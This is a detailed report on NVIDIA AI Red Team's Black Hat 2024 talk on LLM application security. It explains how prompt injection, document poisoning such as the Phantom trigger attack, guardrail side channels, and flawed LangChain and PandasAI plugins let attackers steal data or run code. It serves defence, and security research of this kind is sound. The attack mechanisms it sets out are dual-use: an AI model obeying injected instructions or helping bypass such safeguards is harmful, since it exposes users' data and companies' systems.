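# NVIDIA AI Red Team's Practical LLM Security Lessons at Black Hat USA 2024

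## The talk, its evidence and how LLM applications work

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. On its own, it takes in text and returns text. Companies make it more useful by building applications around it that search internal documents, query databases or run code according to what the model writes. An attacker would also want to reach those connections. LLM security deals with how someone could use the model to read, alter or disrupt data or systems without permission, and what developers can do about it.

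On 7 August 2024, Rich Harang, a principal security architect at the chip maker NVIDIA, gave a talk at Black Hat USA, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. The talk, *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), summarized what NVIDIA's product security staff and its AI Red Team had learned from testing and securing dozens of LLM systems. A red team attacks its own organization's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Most of the problems Harang described came from how developers had connected models to documents and other software, and his remedies were largely those that security engineers already used for ordinary applications.

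### The speaker, the team and the scope

Harang earned a doctorate in statistics and applied probability in 2010. He then worked on machine learning for network security at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, on malware detection at Sophos and on login security at Duo Security before joining NVIDIA in August 2022. He also contributed to the first version of the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs, a widely used list of security risks. NVIDIA's *Discover How AI Is Revolutionizing Cybersecurity at Black Hat and DEF CON* lists his talk at 10:20 on a Wednesday morning. It was one of more than 100 briefings at the event, and Black Hat (2024) counted over 20,000 people on site.

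NVIDIA introduced its AI Red Team in June 2023 as a mix of data scientists and offensive security professionals, whose job is to break into systems. The team's assessments covered ordinary technical vulnerabilities, weaknesses of the model itself, and "harm and abuse", which includes bias. Harang's talk was narrower. At the start, he set aside ethics, fairness and trustworthiness as important but not "security" in his sense, and he kept to a list of properties he abbreviated as CIAAN. The letters usually stand for confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody can alter it without permission), availability (the system works when people need it), authentication (the system can establish who is using it) and non-repudiation (nobody can later deny what they did).

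He also passed quickly over attacks on the model alone. Three slides list poisoning the training data, hiding malicious code in a model file, recovering private training examples, and copying the model by querying it many times. Harang called these attacks important but well covered elsewhere. In his abstract, reprinted in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, he complained that most research looked either at social harms or at the model in isolation, and that the application around the model got less attention although most of the "non-transferable risk" lay there. The abstract doesn't define that phrase, but it presumably means risk that a company cannot pass on to the model's supplier.

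Harang did not count jailbreaking as a security issue "unless you really squint hard". Jailbreaking means getting a model to disobey its developer's instructions or its guardrails, which are filters or instructions meant to stop it from accepting or producing certain content. His interview in TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024) helps explain why. Jailbreakers get the answer they wanted, but nobody else's session changes. A company worried about embarrassing screenshots may see it differently, and NVIDIA's 2023 framework included reputational risk among the things the Red Team should uncover. Excluding jailbreaks makes sense for a talk about who can read or change what, but it does not show that they are harmless.

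### How an LLM produces text

Harang reduced text generation to a loop that most basic LLM services run:

1. The software passes the current text to the model.
2. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next.
3. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
4. It appends that token to the text.
5. If the text has met a stopping condition, such as a maximum length, the software returns it to the user. Otherwise the loop starts again with the longer text.

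His example begins with "This was the work". One pass adds "of", the next adds "his", and so on.

Because step 3 is a random draw, an unlikely token will turn up sooner or later. If a bad token has probability *ε* at each step, and the steps are independent, an answer of *n* tokens contains at least one bad token with probability 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an illustrative *ε* of one in 10,000 and an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is about 9.5%. In the talk's example, the model draws "ing" straight after "his", which makes "hising". The loop never deletes a token, so the model has to continue from there. Harang showed several possible continuations, including a sentence about snakes coiled in the shadows, as if the word had been "hissing".

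An attacker can make more use of the fact that the loop has only one input, a single string of text containing the developer's instructions, the user's question, any document the application has fetched and the model's own words so far. Harang illustrated this with a request to translate a passage into German. The passage itself said, in effect, to translate nothing and just give the square root of 144. He showed three possible replies. The model might answer 12, translate the passage as a human translator would, or translate it and then add that the square root is 12.

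All three are plausible continuations of the text, but the person who wrote the request wanted only the plain translation. A human reader understands that the colon after "Translate this into German" ends the instruction and introduces the material. To the model, the colon is one more token that shifts the probabilities. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that conventional software keeps code and data apart by design. In a prompt, delimiters and labels are good practice but not a hard security boundary.

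### Prompt injection and the trust boundary

Prompt injection exploits this shared channel with text that makes an LLM follow the attacker's instructions instead of the application's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in a document, an email or a web page that the application later reads for someone else. Speaking as the attacker, Harang described the indirect kind to TechTarget: "I stick something into this document database, and then it comes back." If another user asks a question and the search retrieves that document, the attacker can influence what that user sees.

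NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, a February 2025 post, rates indirect prompt injection as more serious than direct injection, which typically affects only the attacker's own session. That holds as long as the output is only displayed. If an application runs code that the model has written, a direct injection can reach the company's server, as in one of the talk's cases. According to the same post, an attack in practice needs both a way to get the attacker's data into the system and a downstream effect that the data can trigger.

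This leads fairly directly to Harang's main design rule, which is to put the LLM inside its own trust boundary. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and needs checking. Anyone who can supply input to the LLM can influence its output. If a database runs whatever query the LLM writes, anyone who can get text into the prompt indirectly has the LLM's permissions on that database. The developer cannot fix this inside the model, because the model cannot reliably tell who wrote which text, so the output has to be checked before anything acts on it. The same rule applies even without an attacker, because a query malformed by random error can also do damage.

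NVIDIA had already given similar advice in *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications*, from November 2023, which recommends treating every LLM response as potentially untrustworthy and keeping identity and permission checks outside the model. If an application identifies the current user to the model in the prompt, a skilled attacker can use prompt injection to impersonate someone else.

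Harang also said that LLMs "don't reason" but make statistical predictions, and that a model cannot go back and correct a token once the software has drawn it. Both claims reflect the technology of 2024. Developers have since trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows one such model trying a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as answers to a riddle before it settles correctly on the coffee bean. In most leading systems the earlier token still stays in the text, but the model can correct the mistake later in the text. It does not always do so. When *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted errors in models' written reasoning, some runs recovered and others carried the error through to a wrong answer. Models of another design, such as the one Engels, McDougall and colleagues examined in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*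 (2026), can revise earlier tokens while they work on a block of text.

Despite these changes, LLMs still receive instructions and data through the same channel. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists that separation as an open research problem and calls most current attempts at it "best-effort heuristics". So although the part of Harang's argument based on random error has weakened since 2024, the part based on attackers has not, and it is enough to justify the rule.

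### Three designs, and who decides the next step

An LLM alone has only the information in its training data, has no record of a conversation unless the application supplies one, and in 2024 was poor at tasks such as arithmetic. Developers add other components to make up for these limits. Harang wrote that this is "where the trouble starts" and described three designs that give the LLM increasing freedom.

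A plain chatbot has no tools, and the developer's code controls each step. Each message triggers one run of the generation loop, and the code adds the exchange to the conversation history for the next turn. The prompt contains only text from the developer, the user and the model's earlier replies, so a user who injects instructions mostly affects their own conversation.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application searches a document store and adds what it finds to the prompt. A model first turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the application retrieves the documents whose embeddings are closest. The LLM then receives the question with those documents and writes the answer. The developer's code fixes the order of these steps, so they are as predictable as the chatbot's, but anyone who can get a document into the store can also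 put words into the prompt.

In the third design, the LLM itself chooses which tools to use. A tool, called a plugin in 2024, is code that acts on the model's output, for example by querying a database. Harang's example was ReAct, a pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. It picks a tool, fills in the tool's parameters, reads the result and picks again, until it selects a special tool called "FINISH". An application that works this way is an agent. Whatever a tool returns goes back into the same prompt, so a web page that the agent reads at one step can influence which tool it uses next.

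In practice, the difference affects what a developer can check in advance. NVIDIA's 2025 post sorts systems into four levels: a single model call (level 0), a fixed sequence of calls (level 1), systems in which the model chooses at fixed points (level 2), and systems in which it freely decides what to call and when to stop (level 3). Up to level 2, a developer can list every path that data might take. At level 3, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with five tools and ten steps could in principle follow 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, different sequences. The two-pass RAG described in the talk fits level 1, but NVIDIA places its own enterprise RAG template at level 2, so RAG systems can fall at different levels.

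In NVIDIA's view, an agent's risk depends on its tools as well as its freedom to choose steps. An agent without sensitive tools can do little worse than misinform. A sensitive tool used in a fixed sequence may be fairly safe if the developer keeps untrusted text away from it. Agents are hardest to secure when they can choose their own steps and use tools that spend money, send email or run code.

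### What kind of evidence the talk offers

Harang's findings are case reports. He included only problems the team had observed. He changed minor details for privacy or security, but wrote that none of the changes affected the security considerations. He also warned that RAG applications were over-represented because they were among the most common applications the team saw.

In the abstract, he promised to show which attacks were "most common and most impactful". The slides list flaws but don't give the number of applications the team tested or how many had each flaw. WWT's *Black Hat 2024 Recap* (2024), by two attendees from the IT company World Wide Technology, lists three problems from the talk (plugin issues, indirect prompt injection and poorly documented trust boundaries) and calls the plugin issues the most serious. That ranking may well reflect sound professional judgement, but outsiders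 have no figures to check it against. In October 2025 NVIDIA published a follow-up, *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*, which again refers to "dozens" of applications and lists the three most significant findings, still without figures for each.

A case report can establish that a flaw occurs and how it works. One application that leaks salary files through its search function shows that such leaks can happen, and the mechanism is likely to interest every developer with a similar design. Estimating how often a flaw occurs also requires knowing how many applications of each kind were tested. Suppose a team finds flaws in six of 30 applications that search documents and four of 10 that run code. Retrieval flaws would be the most common in its notes, although the applications that run code failed twice as often (40% against 20%). Harang himself says RAG is over-represented,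 so his cases could easily follow this pattern. They also come from one company, whose developers may share habits and libraries, and from one team, which will tend to find what it knows how to look for.

The word "observed" is also ambiguous. Harang wrote of problems in deployed systems, but according to the 2025 follow-up, the team evaluates systems before they reach production, and the short-term remedy for one of the most serious cases in the talk was to block the release. Testers therefore caught at least some of the flaws before release, and these are little evidence of how often real attackers attempt the same thing.

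Public sources support some of the material in the slides. Two of the plugin flaws are listed in the CVE catalogue, a public record of known software vulnerabilities. Both were in old versions of LangChain, a toolkit for building LLM applications. The Phantom attack, which plants a poisoned document in a RAG store, comes from a published experiment.

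## What went wrong in document retrieval

A RAG application needs read permissions, which determine which documents it may use to answer a particular person, and write permissions, which determine whose text can enter the document store and, from there, other people's prompts. A company can get one right and the other wrong. For example, if each employee can search only their own files but strangers can add to those files, the strangers can influence the answers even though no secrets leak. Harang presented three cases in which private information reached the wrong people, and one in which somebody planted a document to corrupt a victim's results.

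### Careless permissions and good search

Enterprise RAG is meant to let an employee ask one question across everything the company has written. According to Harang, employees are very bad at restricting documents correctly and keeping those restrictions up to date, while RAG systems are "really good at search".

Suppose a manager saves a salary spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company can open. The file is safe only because it is hard to find. The mistake may go unnoticed for years, because a colleague would have to know the folder or guess a word in the file name. RAG retrieval compares meanings, so a colleague who asks what senior engineers earn may get the figures without knowing that the file exists, and without the application bypassing any permission.

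In its October 2025 follow-up to the talk, NVIDIA gave three common causes of such leaks:

1. The permissions are wrong at the source, for example in Google Workspace or the documentation tool Confluence, and the RAG store copies the error.
2. The RAG store doesn't reproduce the source's permissions, often because the software that fills it uses an over-permissioned "read" token. (A token in this sense is a digital credential.) Software that can open every folder will copy every folder. Unless it also copies the list of people allowed to open each file, the application cannot tell who should see what.
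3. Changes arrive late. If an employee loses access to a file at noon and the store updates overnight, the application can keep answering from that file all afternoon.

For errors at the source, Harang recommended removing "messy" collections until someone has cleaned them, and teaching employees how to label and restrict sensitive documents. He also suggested using the RAG tool itself to search for badly secured files. Removing collections gives up part of what the company wanted from the system, possibly for a long time if it has decades of shared folders. Searching gives up less, but it finds only what somebody thinks to look for. Passwords would be a good first search. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a Black Hat talk from the security consultancy NCC Group, Brauchler (2025) reported administrator, root and default passwords exposed through RAG, so the problem is not limited to NVIDIA's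 applications.

Over-permissioned tokens and late updates are faults in the application, so cleaning up folders will not fix them. In its 2023 guidance, NVIDIA recommended retrieving only documents that the current user may open, rather than training a model on sensitive documents, because a document store can check who is asking. It acknowledged that passing on each user's authorization and tracking document permissions makes the application more complex. Checking the source again for each question would solve the problem of late updates, but would add work to every search.

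### Private notes in the logs

Even when retrieval respects every permission, the retrieved text can end up somewhere else afterwards. In Harang's example, he keeps his notes on job interviews on his company laptop and builds a RAG application to search them, using an LLM in the cloud. Only he has used the application, and when he asks it for a summary of his recent interviews, he gets a good one.

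The LLM service, however, logs prompts and responses. RAG puts long verbatim excerpts from the notes into the prompt, and the response condenses them. Anyone who can read the logs can now read what Harang thought of the candidates. NVIDIA's 2023 post includes a diagram of this flaw, with the user's device and the document store inside one confidentiality boundary and the logging system inside another.

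Harang told developers to ask who can read the logs, what goes into them, and whether that matches the permissions on the original documents. For most flaws in the talk he joked that "unfortunately" this was just how the technology worked. Logging he called an easy one, and he ranked the options from best to bad:

| Rank | The company runs the model | Another company runs the model |
|---|---|---|
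| Best | Nobody logs prompts or responses | The contract rules out logging them |
| Good | Logging is off unless users turn it on, or users can turn it off for good | Users can turn logging off for good, and the contract limits who may read the logs and why |
| OK | Users can turn logging off for each request, or very few people may read and use the logs | Users can turn logging off for each request |
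| Bad | The team operating the model always gets everything | The provider can do what it likes with the data |

A switch for each request presumably ranks low because a user who forgets it once has already put the text in the log.

Storing no prompts, the policy Harang ranked best, has a drawback that his ranking leaves out. Developers use logs to find faults, and security staff use them to notice attacks. In its 2023 post, NVIDIA recommended logging and alerts to catch people trying to extract training data, and Harang advised in his slides watching for repeated identical queries. A company that stores no prompts would have to do this monitoring as requests arrive, and would have less evidence to examine if it discovered an attack weeks later. For an application that handles sensitive documents and is likely to be attacked, a log that very few people can open may be the better choice, although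 Harang rated it only "OK".

### What a refusal gives away

Cleaning up permissions is slow, so a company may instead put a guardrail in front of the model that blocks any mention of a secret project. Harang showed how the guardrail can reveal the project's name. A user asks the assistant what it knows about "project c" and then "project cass", and both times it replies that it can find no references. When the user asks about "project cassiterite", the assistant says it can't discuss that.

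The user has learned that the project exists and that the company considers it sensitive. The difference between the two replies reveals this, even if the model has never seen a document about the project. In this example the filter reacts only to the full name, so an attacker has to ask a separate question for each guess, which is a small obstacle if the attacker knows that the company names its projects after minerals.

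Harang credited the idea, with a question mark, to Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. They define a privacy side channel as a component around the model that lets an attacker learn much more than the model alone would reveal. One of their examples is a filter that stops a coding assistant from reproducing its training data word for word. Any passage the assistant produces cannot have been in the training data, but when it fails to produce a passage, either the filter blocked it or the model gave the text a low probability. To tell which, the attacker repeats the passage many times in the prompt, so that any capable model would continue it. If the continuation still doesn't appear, the filter almost certainly blocked it.

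The researchers tried a version of this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with millions of users, using successive changes to a popular open-source project. With its filter on, Copilot could reproduce every change made after October 2021, so they inferred that its training data ended then. In a second experiment, they added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the blocklist of a simulated filter around GPT-Neo, a family of open models. By testing one token at a time, they recovered about 90% of the keys, with roughly 340,000 queries on average. The models had not memorized the keys, so the leak came entirely from the filter.

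Other users' queries can leak in a similar way. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a published defence that rejects any image too similar to one already submitted. By submitting images themselves, they could tell without error which of 2,000 images other users had sent. NVIDIA's 2023 post describes a milder case, in which a search plugin stores recent queries and answers repeated ones faster, so an attacker could work out what other people had asked about by timing the responses.

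None of these experiments used a RAG application with a list of forbidden project names, so they support Harang's case by analogy. They also suggest that an obvious fix, giving the same reply for "blocked" and "not found", might not be enough. The simulated filter around GPT-Neo silently substituted another token instead of announcing a refusal, and the attack still worked. An employee could likewise ask the assistant to repeat a list of minerals and see which one was missing.

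Harang concluded that guardrails suit content moderation and managing conversations with well-meaning users, but are generally less effective as security tools. Users can also get around word filters by encoding the text. A year later, Brauchler similarly criticized developers who treat guardrails as a first-order security control. Harang instead proposed blocking the sensitive documents themselves or, better, controlling what enters the store, because a model cannot leak a document it has no access to. The drawback is that people working on Project X lose the assistant for their own project unless the company builds them a separate store or gets its document permissions right.

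### A document planted for one person

Write access can be a problem even when an application contains no secrets. NVIDIA's earlier post *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* describes a hypothetical application that answers questions about people's favourite books, using entries collected through a web form. Without breaking into anything, an attacker uses the form as intended to submit a statement that all other information is out of date and that everyone loves one particular book. The search retrieves this entry along with the genuine ones, and the model names the attacker's book no matter whom the question is about.

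The post recommends limiting the length of entries, converting them to a fixed format and sending unusual ones to a human reviewer. These remedies suit book titles, which have a predictable form. For text without a predictable form, such as reports, wikis and emails, the post advises developers to consider the risk of letting everyone who has ever had write access communicate directly with the LLM.

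Harang's case was an indirect prompt injection aimed at one person. An attacker created a malicious Google document and shared it with the victim silently, presumably without the usual notification. The victim's RAG application searched the documents the victim could open, which now included the malicious one. When a question matched that document, the attacker's text entered the prompt.

The read permissions worked correctly, which made the attack more precise. The attacker had shared the document only with the victim, so a colleague or a security analyst investigating the victim's complaint would have got a normal answer to the same question. NVIDIA's 2025 post says that this narrow targeting can make detection extremely difficult. It describes write access as an early step in many longer attacks, which may end in false answers on one topic or theft of the user's documents.

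### The Phantom experiment

Harang's slides don't show how often the planted document changed the victim's answers. For evidence on that kind of question, the talk cited *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attack that needs only one document. The attack stays dormant until a user's question contains a trigger, such as the name of a brand or celebrity.

The planted passage has to do two things. First, the search must retrieve it for questions that contain the trigger and ignore it for all others. The researchers took a set of ordinary questions *q*, made a second set by adding the trigger *t*, and looked for a passage *p* that minimized the average of

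sim(*p*, *q*) − sim(*p*, *q* + *t*),

where "sim" measures how close two embeddings are. A low value means that the passage is far from the ordinary questions and close to the same questions with the trigger. They found suitable wording by replacing one token at a time. Simply repeating the trigger word did not work, and passages made that way never reached the top five results.

Second, the model must obey the instruction in the passage. Some models obeyed instructions written in plain language. For others, the researchers computed an extra string of tokens that overcame their safety training.

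The researchers ran each main test three times, using a public collection of more than eight million passages and 25 real questions per trigger. Contriever, a public embedding model, supplied the top five passages to one of four small open models: Vicuna-7B, Meta's Llama 3 8B and two versions of Google's Gemma. The researchers also tested two larger OpenAI models.

| Effect on the answer | Models | Without the attack | With the attack |
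|---|---|---|---|
| States a hostile opinion of the trigger | Four open models | 0% | 80–96% |
| Refuses to answer | Four open models | 7–57% | 67–100% |
| Refuses to answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | No figure | 51–68% |
| Refuses to answer | GPT-4 | No figure | 11–25% |

The hostile opinions are the clearest result, since no model produced them without the planted passage. The refusals are harder to attribute to the attack. The larger Gemma model already refused 57% of the questions about Spotify, and the attack raised this only to 67%. GPT-4's refusal rates with the attack are lower than some of the small models' rates without it. There is no figure for GPT-4 without the attack, so some of its refusals may have been unrelated to it.

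The attack's success also depended on the embedding model. With Contriever, the search missed the planted passage for at most 11% of questions. With DPR, another public model, it missed the passage for 29% to 62% of questions, even though the researchers had optimized the passage for DPR. A passage made for Contriever never reached DPR's top five results. These findings support Harang's "bonus" advice to avoid off-the-shelf embedding models, since an attacker can download the same model and practise on it. Companies that follow this advice have to train or adapt their own.

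Keeping the embedding model private does not guarantee protection, however. The researchers also attacked Chat with RTX, NVIDIA's application for running RAG on a personal computer, without knowing which embedding model it used. A passage made for Contriever still came up first, and the application responded that it hated Xbox. In another test, on about 50,000 Enron emails, a planted passage made the application print the emails it had retrieved. Both tests were demonstrations, without reported success rates. The emails appeared on the user's own screen, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to collect them. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA.

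The laboratory result adds a measured effect to Harang's case report. The researchers could ask the same questions with and without the planted document, so they could attribute the change in the answers to it. They could also vary the model, the search and the trigger to see what mattered. But they put the document into the store themselves, while Harang's case report shows that an ordinary sharing feature can put one there.

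Neither source shows how often attackers try it. The percentages apply to models from 2024 and to a handful of famous names. Only about half of the 198 trigger words the researchers tested on the search step succeeded more than once.

Later work has looked at other versions of the attack. *Phantom* attacks any question that contains a trigger, whereas *PoisonedRAG* (2025) attacks specific questions chosen in advance. Lawrence Technological University's *RAG Security* reports that *PoisonedRAG* succeeded more than 90% of the time with five coordinated documents, but that a model may ignore a planted falsehood if its training strongly favours the truth. Training probably offers little protection on questions about a company's internal affairs, which the model has never learned about. *PoisonedRAG* notes that an insider could plant text in a private company database.

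### Why write access is hard to remove

Harang's first recommendation was to put access control on the RAG database, and he told companies that couldn't to "expect bad results". In 2025 NVIDIA explained that many can't because broad write access is often part of what makes the application useful. For example, anyone who knows an employee's email address can add text to a database that includes the employee's inbox, but a summary of the day's email is valuable because other people wrote the messages.

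NVIDIA suggested letting users exclude external email or search it separately. Excluding it protects summaries from strangers' messages, but a salesperson's summary would then leave out email from customers. Searching it separately keeps strangers' messages from affecting answers about internal matters. However, the user then has two sets of results to read, and strangers' messages can still affect the external set.

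For shared documents, NVIDIA proposed a choice between retrieving only the user's own files, including files from people in the same organization, and including everything. Retrieving only the user's own files would have kept the silently shared document out of the victim's results, but it would also have excluded every useful document written by a colleague. The organization setting blocks the attack only if the attacker is outside the organization and has not taken over an employee's account.

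Harang also favoured specialized assistants that draw only on vetted sources. NVIDIA's example was human resources, where a small group can control the official documents. This is probably the strongest proposal for questions with an official answer, but somebody has to keep each collection up to date, and the assistant can't help with anything outside it. Harang's advice to link every answer to its source documents has much smaller drawbacks. Users who check the links may notice an unfamiliar file and become suspicious.

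NVIDIA's 2025 list also includes a guardrail that checks whether retrieved documents are relevant to the question. It could catch a stray instruction in an unrelated file, but a false document on the right subject would pass. Chaudhari and colleagues are also cautious about automatic defences. Attackers can evade filters that look for unnatural text. Digital signatures could show who wrote each document, but somebody would have to issue and manage the keys, and the store would lose any unsigned documents. One published method offers a mathematical guarantee against a limited amount of poisoning. It has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, which requires more computation and, according to Chaudhari and colleagues, most likely makes the system less useful.

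## What went wrong in plugins and displayed output

A planted document can make a RAG application give a wrong answer or, if the application has plugins, take an action. Harang listed plugin flaws first among the problems his team had seen, and most of these flaws came from the same two-step design. The plugin has the LLM translate a request into Python code, a database query or a web address, then runs the code, sends the query or fetches the address. He called such plugins "overprivileged, unparameterized", meaning that they have more permissions than they need and that the LLM writes all of the code, query or address instead of filling in a few checked values.

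### Where the trust boundary moves

NVIDIA's 2023 post *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* examines a plugin that answers mathematical questions, such as what the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers is. The plugin inserts the user's question into a prompt template, a fixed text that tells the LLM to write Python code for the problem. A Python interpreter runs the code, and the plugin returns the result.

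The real trust boundary lies between the LLM and the interpreter, because a user can tell the LLM to reproduce code unrelated to mathematics, and the interpreter will run it. A developer who trusts the template to limit the LLM to mathematical code places the boundary between the user and the plugin instead, and so doesn't check the code before it runs.

### Three flaws in LangChain

The mathematics plugin came with LangChain, and NVIDIA found the same pattern in two other LangChain plugins. The mathematics plugin allowed remote code execution, which let attackers run their own code on someone else's machine. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the official catalogue entry, lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

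Another plugin, APIChain, had the LLM write a web address and then fetched it. An attacker could substitute a different address, and the request would come from the company's server, which may be able to reach internal systems that the attacker can't. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. MITRE's *CVE-2023-32786* (2023) adds that the fetched page could carry further injected text into later steps.

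SQLDatabaseChain used an LLM to translate questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Because the LLM wrote the entire query, an attacker only had to ask for a different one. In an ordinary SQL injection, the attacker has to insert query syntax into a field meant for a value, such as a name.

NVIDIA tested all three attacks with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model and expected other models to need slightly different wording. Someone outside NVIDIA had publicly reported the code-execution flaw to LangChain on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. LangChain did not fix it immediately, so NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March. NVIDIA reported the other two flaws to LangChain on 20 April. On 31 July, LangChain (2023) announced that it had moved all components with CVEs into a separate experimental package, and thanked Harang and NVIDIA.

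The sources differ on which versions were vulnerable. The table compares the official records, including MITRE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) for the SQL flaw, with NVIDIA's post and *PYSEC-2026-1508* (2026) from OSV, an open vulnerability database.

| Plugin | Severity | Affected versions in the CVE record | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (llm_math) | 9.8 | Up to 0.0.131 | NVIDIA: its exploit no longer worked as of 0.0.141 |
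| Web requests (APIChain) | 7.5, from OSV | Up to 0.0.155 | NVIDIA: apparently still exploitable in 0.0.193; OSV: vulnerable before 0.0.329 |
| Database (SQLDatabaseChain) | 7.5 | Before 0.0.247 | NVIDIA: apparently still exploitable in 0.0.193 |

A company relying on the CVE record for APIChain could have wrongly considered version 0.0.200 safe. NVIDIA's post also says that LangChain had removed the affected plugins from its latest version, whereas OSV lists the main package as vulnerable until 0.0.329. This may be because MITRE published the APIChain record only in October 2023, after LangChain had moved the components with known CVEs.

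The SQL flaw appears as CVE-2023-32785 in NVIDIA's post and as CVE-2023-36189 in Harang's slides. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, includes a notice that the first number is a duplicate and that everyone should use the second. GitLab's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023) keeps the withdrawn description, which links to the same demonstration by Harang as the record for CVE-2023-36189.

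The withdrawn duplicate, however, had a severity of 9.8 and described running arbitrary code against the database service. The record that replaced it has a severity of 7.5 and mentions only the theft of information. The lower score probably understates the danger where the plugin's database account can also change data. ZenML's *Security Learnings from LLM Production Deployments*, which summarizes a talk by a member of NVIDIA's team, describes a model that complied when an attacker politely asked it to delete a table.

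These records let outsiders check the team's claims. Anyone can install an old version of LangChain, read the code and try the linked demonstration. Other people found the code-execution flaw independently, and Harang credited a GitHub user with also reporting the SQL flaw. For his anonymous cases, readers have only his account. The records don't show how many companies used the plugins. The U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA later added notes to all three records that list exploitation as "none", which suggests that it knew of no attacks, although an attack on a company's internal chatbot might never become public.

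### The data-analysis application

Harang presented one of the anonymous cases as a more realistic example of remote code execution. The application answered questions about a set of data in four stages:

1. A guardrail checked whether the question was on topic.
2. An LLM wrote Python code to answer it.
3. The application ran the code on data it had already loaded, inside a "Python jail" that permitted only part of the language.
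4. The user received plots and a written analysis.

The developers had tried to secure the application with two barriers, a guardrail and a jail. But the application showed users the intermediate results, including the guardrail's, so an attacker could see whether an attempt had passed the guardrail and adjust the next one. The jail also left an indirect route to `os`, the Python module that gives programs access to the operating system.

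Kai Greshake of the Red Team supplied an exploit that passed through every stage and ran a command on the server. Harang called it a prompt injection "onion" because it had a layer for each obstacle. The insecure jail was a more serious fault than the visible intermediate results, because a secure one would have limited even an attacker who could see them all to analysing the data.

Harang did not name the software. A year later, *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) showed an exploit with the same five layers under CVE-2024-12366, a flaw in PandasAI, an open-source library that turns questions about data into Python or SQL. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes finding the flaw in an internal analytics workflow and lists the layers in the same words as the 2024 slides. The team reported the flaw to the library's maintainers on 27 June 2024,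 about six weeks before Harang's talk.

These sources strongly suggest that the application in the 2024 talk used PandasAI, but none of them says so. The team could have used the same exploit on two applications built with the same library.

The history of the PandasAI flaw also shows how hard it is to filter generated code. An outside researcher publicly reported an initial issue in April 2023. In July 2024 the maintainers released fixes for the attack NVIDIA had demonstrated, but in November NVIDIA sent them a new version of the attack that bypassed the fixes. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) lists versions up to 2.4.3 as vulnerable, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025) rates the severity at 9.8. The maintainers added a separate sandbox and stricter security settings, including a check in which an LLM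 judges whether the code is safe. NVIDIA believes attackers could still bypass the LLM check and regards isolation as the only reliable boundary.

### Parameterization in a weather plugin

Harang's first general remedy for plugins was parameterization, in which the LLM fills in only a few checked values in a fixed request.

In the unsafe version, the LLM writes a complete web address and the plugin fetches it. When a user asks about the weather in Oslo, the LLM writes the address of a weather service's Oslo page. An attacker who can influence the prompt may get it to write the address of the company's payroll system instead. The plugin runs on the company's own server, so the request may succeed, and the payroll page may appear in the chat.

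In the parameterized version, the LLM supplies only the name of a city, and ordinary code does the rest:

1. The plugin looks up the name in its own list of cities and stops if it isn't there.
2. It takes the city's coordinates from the list and inserts them into an address that the developer wrote.
3. It fetches that address.
4. It checks that the reply contains a plausible temperature and returns only that number.

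The payroll address fails at step 1 because it is not a city. Step 4 protects the rest of the application if the weather service returns something malicious. Harang told TechTarget that plugins should both receive and return data in a validated format, so that an attacker's text is less likely to enter the next run of the LLM.

An attacker can still make the application report the weather for the wrong city, and can use the choice of city to send a little information to the weather service. With 1,024 cities on the list, each request can carry 10 bits, or roughly two letters. Stealing a document this way would take many requests and access to the service's records.

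LangChain's fix for APIChain falls between these two designs. According to the security company Miggo, it restricts the plugin to a list of permitted domains. The LLM still writes the address, so an attacker can choose any page on a permitted site but cannot reach the payroll system unless its domain is on the list. SemanticDiff's *BUG Add limit_to_domains to APIChain based tools* shows that LangChain later added such a list to its own weather tool, which had stopped working after the fix.

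Parameterization is harder when a plugin has to accept free text. In its earlier best practices, NVIDIA proposed an email plugin that takes a message number, an operation such as "reply" or "forward", and free text only for the body. The plugin could remove HTML from the body and forward messages only to people in the user's address book. An attacker could still influence the email's text but couldn't send it to a stranger.

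### Permissions and plugins that face the internet

Harang also recommended restricting each plugin's permissions. A plugin that answers questions about orders needs permission to read the orders table in the database, but not to delete it or read salaries. Restricting permissions limits the damage if the checks on the plugin's input fail. It can't replace those checks, because a plugin that can read every order could still show one customer another's purchases. To prevent that, the application should take the customer's identity from the login session, not from the LLM.

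NVIDIA proposed a stricter rule for prompts that contain text from several people. Each later plugin call would get the lowest level of permission held by any of them. If an employee asked an assistant to read a stranger's email, the assistant's plugins could then do only what the stranger could do, which is almost nothing. The rule would stop many attacks through planted text, but it would also stop the assistant from entering a supplier's invoice into the accounts.

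A looser alternative in the best practices is for the application to summarize each sensitive action and ask the user to approve it. This keeps the invoice feature, but it relies on users reading the summaries, and people who approve dozens a day may stop reading them.

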